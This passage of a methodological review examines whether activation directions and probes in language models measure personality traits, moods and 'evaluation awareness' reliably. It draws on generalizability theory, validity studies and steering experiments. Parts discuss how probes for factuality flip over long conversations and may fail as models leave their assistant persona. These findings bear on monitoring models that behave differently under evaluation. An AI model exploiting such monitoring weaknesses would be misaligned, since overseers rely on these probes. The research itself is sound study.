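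The 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks because both sides of each contrast contain the same task text. Subtracting one side from the other removes most of what that text contributes and leaves the difference between two fixed paragraphs. A single task text was enough to recover the direction at a cosine of 0.99. Manek's prompts vary more from item to item, and a single item reached only 0.14. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives more typical figures for how many examples a direction needs. For most of 36 behaviour datasets, a direction from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. A check like this is easy and worth doing, but it only shows that a researcher has collected enough examples of one particular kind.

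### Where the error comes from

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides measurement error by source, whereas traditional reliability studies treat it as one quantity. The researcher first specifies what the scores are supposed to distinguish, which in Noël's study is the models. Each choice the researcher could have made differently, such as the prompt framing or the sample of items, is a facet. A study that crosses the facets, testing every model with every combination of framing and item set, can estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each source.

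In Noël's main design, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest came from an interaction between model and framing, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the framing. In the table above, for example, the 7B model has the highest score of the four in the first row and the lowest in the second.

The generalizability coefficient estimates how reliably a design ranks the models. For *k* framings and *n* blocks of items it is

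*Eρ²* = *σ²*ₘ / (*σ²*ₘ + *σ²*ₘ𝓌/*k* + *σ²*ₘᵢ/*n* + *σ²*ᵣₑₛ/*kn*)

Here *σ²*ₘ is the variance between models, *σ²*ₘ𝓌 is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, *σ²*ₘᵢ is the variance from the interaction of model and items, and *σ²*ᵣₑₛ is the remaining variance. Averaging over more framings shrinks only the terms with *k* in the denominator, and averaging over more items shrinks only the terms with *n* in the denominator.

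Noël found that the interaction with framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction with items. Suppose the four variances are 1, 46, 3.4 and 28, in the order of the formula, which comes close to reproducing Noël's published coefficients. The formula then gives these values:

| Framings | Blocks of items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
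| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

With one framing, the usual practice, the coefficient is 0.018. Its square root, 0.13, is the highest correlation we could expect between a single-framing score and any other measure of evaluation awareness in these models. Unlimited test items would barely help, because the 46 stays in the denominator. Researchers often aim for a coefficient of 0.80, which these four models could not reach by adding framings without also adding items. If the models really differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough.

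Noël also found that the score depends on details that published descriptions of the method leave out, such as which layers to search and which tokens to skip. When Noël tried 12 ways of filling these gaps, the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result. A classifier that only counted words could also tell the test items apart, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. To see how well a meaningless direction would score, Noël took Manek's pairs of prompts and randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

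### How far the result reaches

A low coefficient can mean that the measure is poor or that the models hardly differ in the attribute. Four similarly trained models of one family may be about equally aware of tests. When Noël repeated the study on two other families, differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and the coefficient for OLMo-2 was 0.26. The interaction with framing was larger than the difference between models in all three families, but the 0.8% figure comes from one small group of models.

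Coefficients from so few models are also very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated one for the safety scores of five models and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Noël's comparison of cosines is better supported because it used ten models from four families, although the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

A harder objection is that Noël's framings may not all measure the same construct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis requires prompt variants that do. A leaderboard benchmark differs from a live session under human supervision, and a model might reasonably represent the two differently. Noël replies that the published results fall inside the range of the 36 framings, so the set is no more varied than what researchers already use. That supports Noël's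 criticism of those studies, but it does not make the framings equivalent. If they are not, "evaluation awareness" is one name for different things (the jingle fallacy), and the name is still doubtful.

The result also may not carry over to personality, because a paragraph of context can describe being evaluated in many ways, whereas "extraverted" has a fairly settled meaning. Noël's second concept, refusal of harmful requests, is not a personality trait either, and Noël used it only for the comparison with meaningless directions. The study shows that this score is a bad way to compare models, but it does not test whether they represent being evaluated at all.

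### A steadier score for personality traits

The best evidence on the other side comes from Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), gives a model a score from 0 to 100 on each of the Big Five traits, the standard set in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For extraversion, the model answers the same open-ended questions under three instructions: to be outgoing, to be reserved, and a neutral one. A second model rates the outgoing and reserved answers for extraversion. PVNI then uses the activations to find how far the neutral answers lie along the line from the reserved average to the outgoing one, and places the score equally far between the two ratings:

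score = *s*₋ + *c* (*s*₊ − *s*₋), with *c* = (*v*ₙ · *v*ₚ) / (*v*ₚ · *v*ₚ)

Here *s*₋ and *s*₊ are the average ratings of the reserved and outgoing answers, *v*ₚ is the vector from the reserved to the outgoing activations, and *v*ₙ is the vector from the reserved to the neutral ones. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, the average ratings were 15.0 and 75.5 and the final score was 42.9, so the neutral answers lay about 46% of the way from the reserved answers to the outgoing ones.

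Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviations of the scores across sets of questions were as follows.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated open answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
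| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

PVNI also varied least in the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The directions were fairly stable too. Directions from reworded prompts with the same meaning had average cosines of 0.79 for extraversion, 0.87 for neuroticism and 0.92 for agreeableness, far above Noël's 0.37.

Some of the stability comes from the formula. PVNI limits *c* to between 0 and 1, so the score must stay between the two ratings. For agreeableness in Qwen2.5-7B, those ratings were only 80.5 and 98.5 in one run, because the model sounded fairly agreeable even when instructed not to be. A score confined to such a narrow interval will look steady regardless of the activations. The interval for neuroticism was 14.0 to 64.5, so the small spread in its scores is better evidence of stability.

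The two studies tested different kinds of stability. Ma and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning. For example, one instruction describes a "highly outgoing and energetic persona" and another describes someone talkative who is drawn to groups. Noël changed the situation on each side of the contrast. Their scores also differ, because PVNI estimates where one model falls on a scale, while Noël's score measures how well a direction separates two sets of texts. A trait direction could well stay the same when descriptions are reworded and still change when another team defines the trait differently.

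Noël's most serious charge was that the framing decides how models rank. PVNI's ranking seems to depend less on framing for at least one trait. The three models scored 83.6, 94.1 and 90.3 for openness, with standard deviations below 1, so rewording the questions should rarely change their order. On agreeableness, two of the models scored 93.4, so comparing them would mean little. But PVNI put Llama-3-8B's neuroticism at 32, while ratings of its open answers put it at 12, and the small spread of the PVNI score doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

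Researchers commonly use more than one framing of a trait, but not many. For each of 240 traits, Lu and colleagues averaged over five pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also used five pairs for each of its four main personas. Averaging should cancel some of the quirks of individual prompts. But when one model writes all five pairs from one description of the trait, they will share that model's interpretation of it, and the averaged vector doesn't show how much the five differed. *PERSONA* (2026) varied the model that wrote the prompts and found that a very small one still produced effective steering vectors. This shows that the vectors' effects are stable, but two vectors with similar effects can point in different directions.

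Larger changes to the recipe matter more. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built directions for hundreds of traits in Qwen2.5-7B and compared how the traits relate to one another in the model and in people's ratings of fictional characters. The two patterns correlated at 0.78 when the prompts named a character as well as a trait ("You are Petyr Baelish"), and at 0.64 for the same 220 traits when the prompts named only the trait. Much of the broad pattern survives the change, but this does not show that each individual direction stayed the same. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a "risk-taking" direction built from a model's own choices in a gambling task is nearly perpendicular to one built from descriptions of risk-takers.

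### Does a reading mean the same in every role?

Even if many framings yield the same direction, it may be valid only in the setting where researchers found it. Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups. Suppose an anxiety questionnaire includes the statement "I cry easily", and men in some country learn not to admit to crying. A man will tend to score lower than an equally anxious woman, and anyone who compares the averages will mistake a social norm for a difference in anxiety. A measure has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

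For a language model, the groups could be the roles it plays. In the toy model of the first section, the "anxious" direction was (3, 0, 4), and anxious texts had an average projection of 7 and calm ones 2. Suppose the model now plays a pirate, and this adds (3, 0, 4) to every activation. Calm pirate texts then average 7, the same as anxious texts did before. The direction still separates anxious pirate texts from calm ones, but no single alarm threshold works both with and without the role. Alternatively, anxious and calm pirate texts might differ only in the second coordinate. Their projections onto the direction would then be the same, so no threshold could separate them.

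*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looked for changes of the second kind. Researchers normally extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. The study extracted them again while prompts had the model play other personas, and the vectors changed materially. For example, the direction for assertiveness depended on who the model was playing. The changes were consistent across traits and personas, and accompanied differences in how well the vectors worked as probes and how they affected the model when used for steering. The paper warns that probes may get worse when developers most need them, as a model moves away from its assistant persona.

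Models can move away from their default persona in ordinary use. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 leading models from ten organisations during long coding sessions and found substantial changes in how some of them presented themselves. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. We therefore can't safely assume that a model stays in its default persona, although the study measured behaviour and so doesn't show that trait directions changed.

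One result suggests that some directions are much more stable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model into 30 personas and trained a new probe for true and false statements in each version. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original model's probe. The workshop paper instead created its personas with prompts, and it studied character traits rather than truth. A pirate and an assistant may need the same representation of whether Paris is in France, but may be assertive in quite different ways.

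### Over a long conversation

A direction can stay fixed while the examples it separates switch sides. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found this with directions for "factuality" and "ethics" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes/no questions with answers, and trained a probe to tell from the activation at "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was correct. The probe worked well on new questions when no conversation came before them. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Wrong answers now scored as more factual than right ones, and scores along the ethics direction flipped in the same way.

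The first probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to pick out the correct answer whether or not the model was playing the game. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's scores stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that it classified false claims about chakras as factual.

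The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories in the conversation that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The scores hardly changed in the smallest Gemma 3 model in the study, which has 4 billion parameters, so tests on small models may miss the problem.

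Lampinen and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity. The direction may have measured factuality at the start of the conversation and something else later. Or it may have always measured what the current character treats as true, in which case "factuality" was the wrong name from the beginning. The second reading explains why the retrained probe worked on opposite day, when the character knows the right answer and says the reverse as a game, but not with a character who sincerely believes in chakras. The study doesn't establish which reading is correct. It used only a few conversations, and it read the activations after the model had been given an answer, so it cannot show that they caused anything.

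Factuality and ethics are not personality traits, and a direction for sycophancy or anxiety might hold up better. To rely on one in long conversations, researchers would have to test it late in such conversations, using examples about the subject under discussion. A routine check with general questions would have found almost nothing wrong with the factuality probe.

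## Do independent measures of the trait agree with the direction?

A reliable direction also needs convergent validity, meaning other ways of scoring the trait agree with it. Since late 2025, several studies have tested this for personality traits and moods.

### From questionnaires to adjectives

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, needed activations with known Big Five scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and answer a standard 50-item questionnaire as each one, briefly explaining every answer. To the statement "I feel little concern for others", the model disagreed as Tony Soprano, citing loyalty to family and friends, and strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. They used the answers to give each character five trait scores and the explanations as a description of the character.

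The researchers then had the model answer ten everyday questions in keeping with each description and recorded its activations. For each trait, they trained a linear probe to predict the score and used its weights as the trait direction.

Research on people had already tied certain adjectives to high or low scores on each trait. When the model was prompted with these adjectives, the directions cleanly separated the activations for high-trait adjectives from those for low-trait ones, especially in the middle and later layers. This convergence is real but modest, because "I start conversations" and "talkative" mean nearly the same thing. A direction that only tracks text about sociable people would also pass this test.

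Steering clearly changed the model's behavior in only one of three settings. When the model had to choose five of ten statements that suited it, adding the extraversion direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted ones, though half of the statements came from the original questionnaire. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. In open-ended answers, for instance to an unhappy customer, the researchers saw very little change, but they had no precise way to measure it.

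The successful results also came from different vectors. The directions that separated the adjectives came from the last token of the prompt and did not steer reliably. The direction that steered best came from the average over the whole prompt. Both are called "extraversion", so a reader could easily mistake evidence for one vector as evidence for the other.

### Comparing patterns with people

Researchers can also test many directions at once. If extraverted people tend to be less lonely, a model's directions for extraversion and loneliness should point away from each other. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, made this comparison using seven questionnaires completed by 272 Taiwanese university students. The questionnaires covered 16 traits and moods, giving 120 pairwise correlations.

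To find a direction for loneliness, the researchers gave a model prompts containing answers to all 114 questionnaire items. They set the loneliness items to their highest or lowest values and the rest at random, then subtracted the average activations for the low setting from those for the high setting. They could then use the cosine similarity between two traits' directions in place of the correlation between the traits. A Mantel test correlates the 120 cosines with the 120 human correlations, then shuffles the trait labels thousands of times to estimate how often a match at least as good would occur by chance.

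The match reached 0.66 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, 0.42 in the 7-billion version and 0.37 in Llama 3 8B. In all seven base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, it was at most 0.14. Controlling for how similar the items' texts were changed the match by less than 0.03 in every model, so similar wording doesn't explain the result. The choice of layer mattered more. At a fixed depth of about 60%, the match fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in the 14-billion Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.29 in the 7-billion one.

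A match of this kind validates the set of directions as a whole, but it doesn't validate each direction or show that the model uses them. Hsu and colleagues gave models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the answers to the other six. The 14-billion-parameter base model reproduced the human correlations, exaggerating them by about 28%, although its directions matched the human pattern at only 0.13. Either the model can infer one trait from another without such directions, or this method fails to find them in base models.

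The steering results were mixed too. In one run on Llama 8B, steering with directions fitted to the students' data changed the answers in a pattern that matched the human correlations at 0.28, more than expected by chance. A run with the original kind of direction gave 0.14, which could be due to chance. Some of the strongest effects appeared in two 3-billion-parameter models whose directions had shown almost no human structure. Hsu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory and say the results do not show that the model uses the directions to infer one trait from another.

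Geng and colleagues used a much larger set of human ratings, 77 million from 3.4 million volunteers, and their match was 0.77 across all 385 traits. They also projected dialogue from 256 characters they had not used to build the directions, and the resulting profiles agreed with the human ratings. This is closer to an ordinary validity study, because each character gets one score from the direction and another from people. However, the model may recognise a famous character from a few lines, so the direction's score may partly reflect descriptions of that character in the training data.

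### Asking the model itself

The easiest second measure to collect is the model's own rating of itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means probes for four contrasts: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns.

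They read each probe twice, first over the model's reply before the question and then at the start of its answer. The rating should describe the model's state during the earlier reply.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where rating and probe clearly rose together, out of 32 (8 models × 4 states) | 13 | 19 |
| Share of the rating's variance that the probe explained in those cases | 2.0% | 13.6% |

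Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Asking for a rating moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The ratings may therefore agree better with readings taken after the question because both reflect a state that the question created. The probe might also be detecting the number the model is about to write.

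The ratings weren't specific to the state in question either. Of the four probes, the correct one had the strongest link with the rating in 9 of 32 cases, compared with 8 expected by chance. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe (0.77) far more closely than the happiness probe (0.10). The models' ratings of themselves were also linked to their ratings of the user. At the same turn, the four self-ratings correlated positively with one another but the probe readings did not, which suggests that the rating format itself contributed to the correlation.

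The probes could be inaccurate, but they did better on other tests. When Martorell and Bianchi steered with them, a separate judge model picked the reply steered towards the named state in 63% to 97% of comparisons. Replies written under an instruction such as "be happy" also scored higher on the matching probe, but this is weaker evidence because they had built the probes from similar instructions.

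Two other papers give reasons to doubt the self-reports. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that Big Five self-reports were reliable but correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for a questionnaire designed for language models.

Steering can make a probe and a self-report look closely related. In *PERSONA*, most questionnaire scores rose almost linearly with steering strength. Martorell and Bianchi used steering to shift models' self-ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But in the two models where they also tried 20 random directions, only four of the eight probes had a stronger effect than every random direction. A direction can influence what a model writes about its happiness even if the model's happiness ratings barely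 follow that direction in ordinary conversation.

### Judging open-ended behaviour

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) asked steered models what they would do in situations such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog, and scored the answers. For each Big Five trait, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 500 first-person statements as people with the trait and 500 as people with its opposite, then used the statements to build vectors for 14 models. In 11 of these models, steering changed the answers more than a well-established prompting method did, with overall scores 4% to 16% higher. Contrary to what Frising and Balcells saw, steering can therefore affect open-ended answers, at least when researchers search widely for the best layer and strength.

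That search may be circular, because Blas and colleagues chose the settings by scoring answers with classifiers trained on the same statements that had produced the vectors. Such classifiers give high scores to any answer that sounds like the statements. The researchers acknowledged this bias and used GPT-5.1 to score the final comparison, although GPT-5.1 had also written the questions.

Perfect classification meant little in their study. They built a second set of vectors by asking each model whether a statement described it and recording the activation at a supplied "Yes" or "No". Classifiers separated these activations perfectly in every case, which the researchers attributed to the difference between "Yes" and "No" rather than to anything about personality. These vectors almost never produced the strongest steering in open-ended answers. Vectors from the statements themselves produced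 the strongest steering in 89.5% of comparisons, although the statement activations were almost never perfectly separable.

The side effects of steering also differed from the pattern in people. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious, and steering linked the two traits in the same way in 10 of 13 models. Conscientious people also tend to be less neurotic, but only one model showed that link. No model matched the human pattern on all four relationships the researchers checked. Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires the same pattern from every method. The cosines in Hsu and colleagues' best model resembled human correlations, but these steering effects did so only partly. The two studies used different models and traits, so they don't directly contradict each other, but nobody has yet shown that a single set of directions meets the requirement.

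### Checking against ordinary text

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used about two million synthetic stories to build directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as optimism and pessimism. They then tested the directions on text that wasn't written for the purpose, scoring 128,000 real chatbot exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. For each end of each direction, they took the 128 texts with the strongest readings and marked the words around where the reading peaked. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether any of the marked words clearly expressed the named concept.

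Between 49% and 54% of the texts passed, and every direction had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families tested, so the directions are evidently not just responding to quirks of synthetic stories. But these were the top 0.1% of texts, and about half of them failed even though one good phrase was enough to pass. Some concepts may be too rare to have 128 real examples, which would lower the pass rate unfairly. On the other hand, the judge was told the concept and that a detector had marked the words for it, which might have made it more likely to agree. It was also given only texts with high readings, so the test can't measure how many anxious or dishonest passages a direction missed. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

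### When language models supply both measures

Two scores can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose the model that writes the training stories makes anxious characters apologise a lot, and the model that judges the answers treats apologies as a sign of anxiety. Let *s* be how apologetic a reply is:

projection = *s* + *e*₁

judge's rating = *s* + *e*₂

If *s* and the two errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, both scores have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. They therefore correlate at 0.5, although neither depends on anxiety. More data would make this correlation more statistically significant, but it wouldn't make either score a valid measure of anxiety. Ratings from someone who could tell anxious people from merely polite ones would reveal the problem, because they would not correlate with the projection.

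Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't make the same association, and models trained on similar text often do. People also assume that certain traits go together, for example that a warm person is honest, which psychologists call "implicit personality theory". Geng and colleagues note that their human data record shared impressions of characters, not the characters' true dispositions. A model can learn those impressions from human writing, so a match with human raters may come from shared stereotypes.

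The studies differ in how much the two sides of the comparison have in common.

| Study | Material behind the directions | Second measure | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Llama's scores and descriptions of characters | Adjectives that research on people links to each trait | Everyday trait vocabulary |
| Hsu and colleagues | Questionnaire items with extreme answers | Students' answers | The same questionnaire items |
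| Geng and colleagues | Replies in the role of named characters | Volunteers' ratings | The ratings determined which characters the prompts named |
| Martorell and Bianchi | The model's replies under instructions | The model's ratings of itself | The same model |
| Blas and colleagues | Statements that Llama wrote | Answers that GPT-5.1 scored | Possibly similar stereotypes in both models |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Stories by a Qwen and a DeepSeek model | Real text that gpt-oss-120b judged | The same written definition of each concept |

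Geng and colleagues built some of their directions from prompts that named the characters whom volunteers had rated highest or lowest on a trait, so the human ratings helped to build the directions they were then used to test. The match of 0.64 from prompts that named only the trait is a more independent comparison.

Researchers often check a judge model against people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports 91% agreement, but only on pairs where the judge had given one text a very low score and the other a very high one. Geng and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of replies, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (76%). Such checks can rule out a judge with an unusual idea of the trait, but not a stereotype that the judge shares with the annotators.

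Scherbakov and colleagues removed many accidental differences between the two stories in a pair by giving them the same characters and starting situation. They also built directions from stories written by one model and tested them on stories written by another. These directions separated the two kinds of story with scores of 0.993 to 0.998, where 0.5 is chance, although the directions built from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87 with each other.

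Researchers could also write cases that break the stereotype, such as an anxious surgeon who speaks crisply and a serene host who keeps apologising. A judge could rate several traits without knowing which one the researchers had targeted. For some traits, researchers could skip the judge and count how often a model does something specific, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects.

It also matters to report comparisons between different traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's matrix to personas that language models simulate, though not to directions. Two methods of scoring the same trait agreed in 99% of 360 tests, but that agreement exceeded the correlations between different traits scored by the same method in only 71%.

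The evidence so far is good for the weakest claim, that a direction tracks text about its trait. Adjectives, real conversations and web passages all support it for many directions, and high-quality human data support it for some.

Some evidence also supports the claim that a direction represents a general concept. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from stories in four languages and used them to classify stories in a fifth, with median scores of at least 0.997. Barenholtz found that shared vocabulary could explain many probe results, but it is a less likely explanation across languages as different as Mandarin and German. However, the same two models wrote the stories in every language, so a stereotype could have carried over along with the concept.

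None of these studies establishes that a direction measures a disposition of the model itself. They mostly compared characters, texts or traits rather than versions of a model given the same conversations. Martorell and Bianchi came closest by asking about the model's own state, but the ratings barely followed the probe readings taken before the question.

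## Does the direction separate the trait from its neighbours?

A direction called "conscientiousness" can correlate with that trait in questionnaires, judges' ratings and ordinary text and still respond to obedience, calm or general niceness. To justify the name, researchers also need evidence that the direction distinguishes conscientiousness from these neighbours, which is called discriminant validity. As a shortcut, papers on trait directions often argue that two traits are distinct because their directions are nearly perpendicular.

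### What a right angle can show

The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. A near-zero cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show that either one measures a trait. Large cosines are more informative. Even 0.2, which many papers would call nearly perpendicular, is about 13 standard deviations from zero and suggests that the two directions have something in common.

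Perpendicular directions can also give identical scores. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with (1, 0) as the "anxious" direction and (0, 1) as the "hostile" one. If four conversations have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), each conversation's anxiety and hostility scores are equal, so the two scores correlate perfectly. In general, the covariance of the two scores is *v*ᵀΣ*w*, where *v* and *w* are directions of length 1 and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A right angle guarantees uncorrelated scores only if the activations vary equally in every direction, and real activations don't. Campbell and Fiske's matrix contains correlations between scores, so a table of cosines between directions can't replace it.

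Angles also depend on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Ignoring normalisation steps, a model that stored the first coordinate three times as large and read it with weights a third as large would produce the same text. The same two concepts could therefore be perpendicular in one model and close together in another that behaves identically.

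Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product" to settle the choice of units. It measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the gender of the person it describes, are perpendicular. They estimate it from the vectors that convert a model's last activation into word probabilities. A right angle then has a clear meaning, but researchers still need other evidence that two traits can vary independently.

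The measured similarity between two traits can also depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the cosine between the directions for two attributes could range from near zero to strongly negative across layers of one model. A researcher who reports a single layer may have picked one where the traits happen to look independent.

### Perpendicular directions with overlapping effects

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared three lists of traits in three families of models. It reports an effective rank for each list, which estimates how many independent dimensions the directions spread over and is 100% if they are all perpendicular. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs lists scored 97% to 99%, and an ad hoc list scored 85%. Directions can overlap considerably and still score high. By one widely used formula, five directions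 with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair would score about 97%.

The paper concludes that whether trait directions are independent depends mainly on the list of traits, not on the model. That makes sense, because psychologists designed the Big Five to cover different aspects of personality, while an improvised list can easily include near-synonyms. A researcher who finds directions at right angles may therefore have learned only that the words on the list have different meanings. The directions for the Myers-Briggs types did as well as those for the Big Five, even though many personality psychologists reject the Myers-Briggs types.

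The same study also made the directions exactly perpendicular by going through them in order and subtracting from each the part that lies along the earlier ones. This hardly changed the models' behaviour. If steering one trait affected another mainly because their directions overlap, removing the overlap should have made a clear difference.

*PERSONA* is more optimistic, describing the Big Five as approximately perpendicular directions that researchers can add and subtract to compose a personality. But some of the cosines it reports are large: 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". The paper attributes them to stereotypes in the training text and argues from steering experiments that they do little harm. In one experiment, increasing the strength of the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2 while holding "outgoing"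 fixed raised judged agreeableness from 85 to 98 out of 100, and extraversion only from 84 to 86. In another, steering with "nervous" alone raised nervousness from 13 to 97 and carelessness from 3 to 18, although the cosine between those two directions was 0.60. These results show fairly clean separation, but each experiment tracked only one or two neighbouring traits.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) scored all five traits every time and got a very different result. They steered Llama-3-8B up and down on each trait and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference was 4. They then made the directions exactly perpendicular and repeated the experiment.

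| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Change in that trait, perpendicular directions | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
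| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The "openness" direction changed neuroticism more than it changed openness, even when it was perpendicular to the neuroticism direction. A second model, Ministral-8B, also showed large side effects. The perpendicular directions also made the text less fluent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that forcing the directions apart substantially weakened steering.

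*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that perpendicular directions reduce interference when researchers steer two traits at once. Adding two overlapping vectors counts the shared part twice, and removing the overlap corrects this. This doesn't contradict the results of Bhandari and colleagues. They steered one trait at a time, so the side effects they found must have another cause. The later layers of a model transform whatever a researcher adds, and they can turn two perpendicular changes into similar text.

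Cosines thus did not predict side effects in either study. In *PERSONA*, a side effect was only about a fifth as large as the main effect despite a cosine of 0.60. Bhandari and colleagues found side effects about as large as the main effects even when the cosine was zero. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) finds a direction for the combination of traits itself, then measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain, which avoids assuming that traits can be added together.

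### Six occupations

A model playing a lawyer should answer differently from one playing a law professor, even though the two may know the same law. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) built their study of six occupational roles around such neighbours, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporations law and a general professor. A direction that tracked only legal vocabulary would not separate the lawyer from the law professor, and one that tracked only an academic tone would not separate the two professors.

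The researchers gave every role the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, they took the model's activation under the role prompt and subtracted its activation under the default prompt, which removes most of what the question contributes. They then averaged the differences, giving the two kinds of question equal weight. They repeated this 30 times for each role in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

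The directions for close roles were far from perpendicular. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama. They were still distinct, because each of the 30 repeats was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. The directions also stayed mostly distinct when the subject changed. In Qwen, a direction from a role's own field had an average cosine of 0.79 with the same role's direction from other fields, and 0.37 with other roles' directions. The figures for Llama were 0.77 and 0.55. This is the kind of comparison Campbell and Fiske's second requirement calls for, with two sets of questions in place of two methods. The main exception was Llama's cashier, whose direction from other fields often resembled a different role's.

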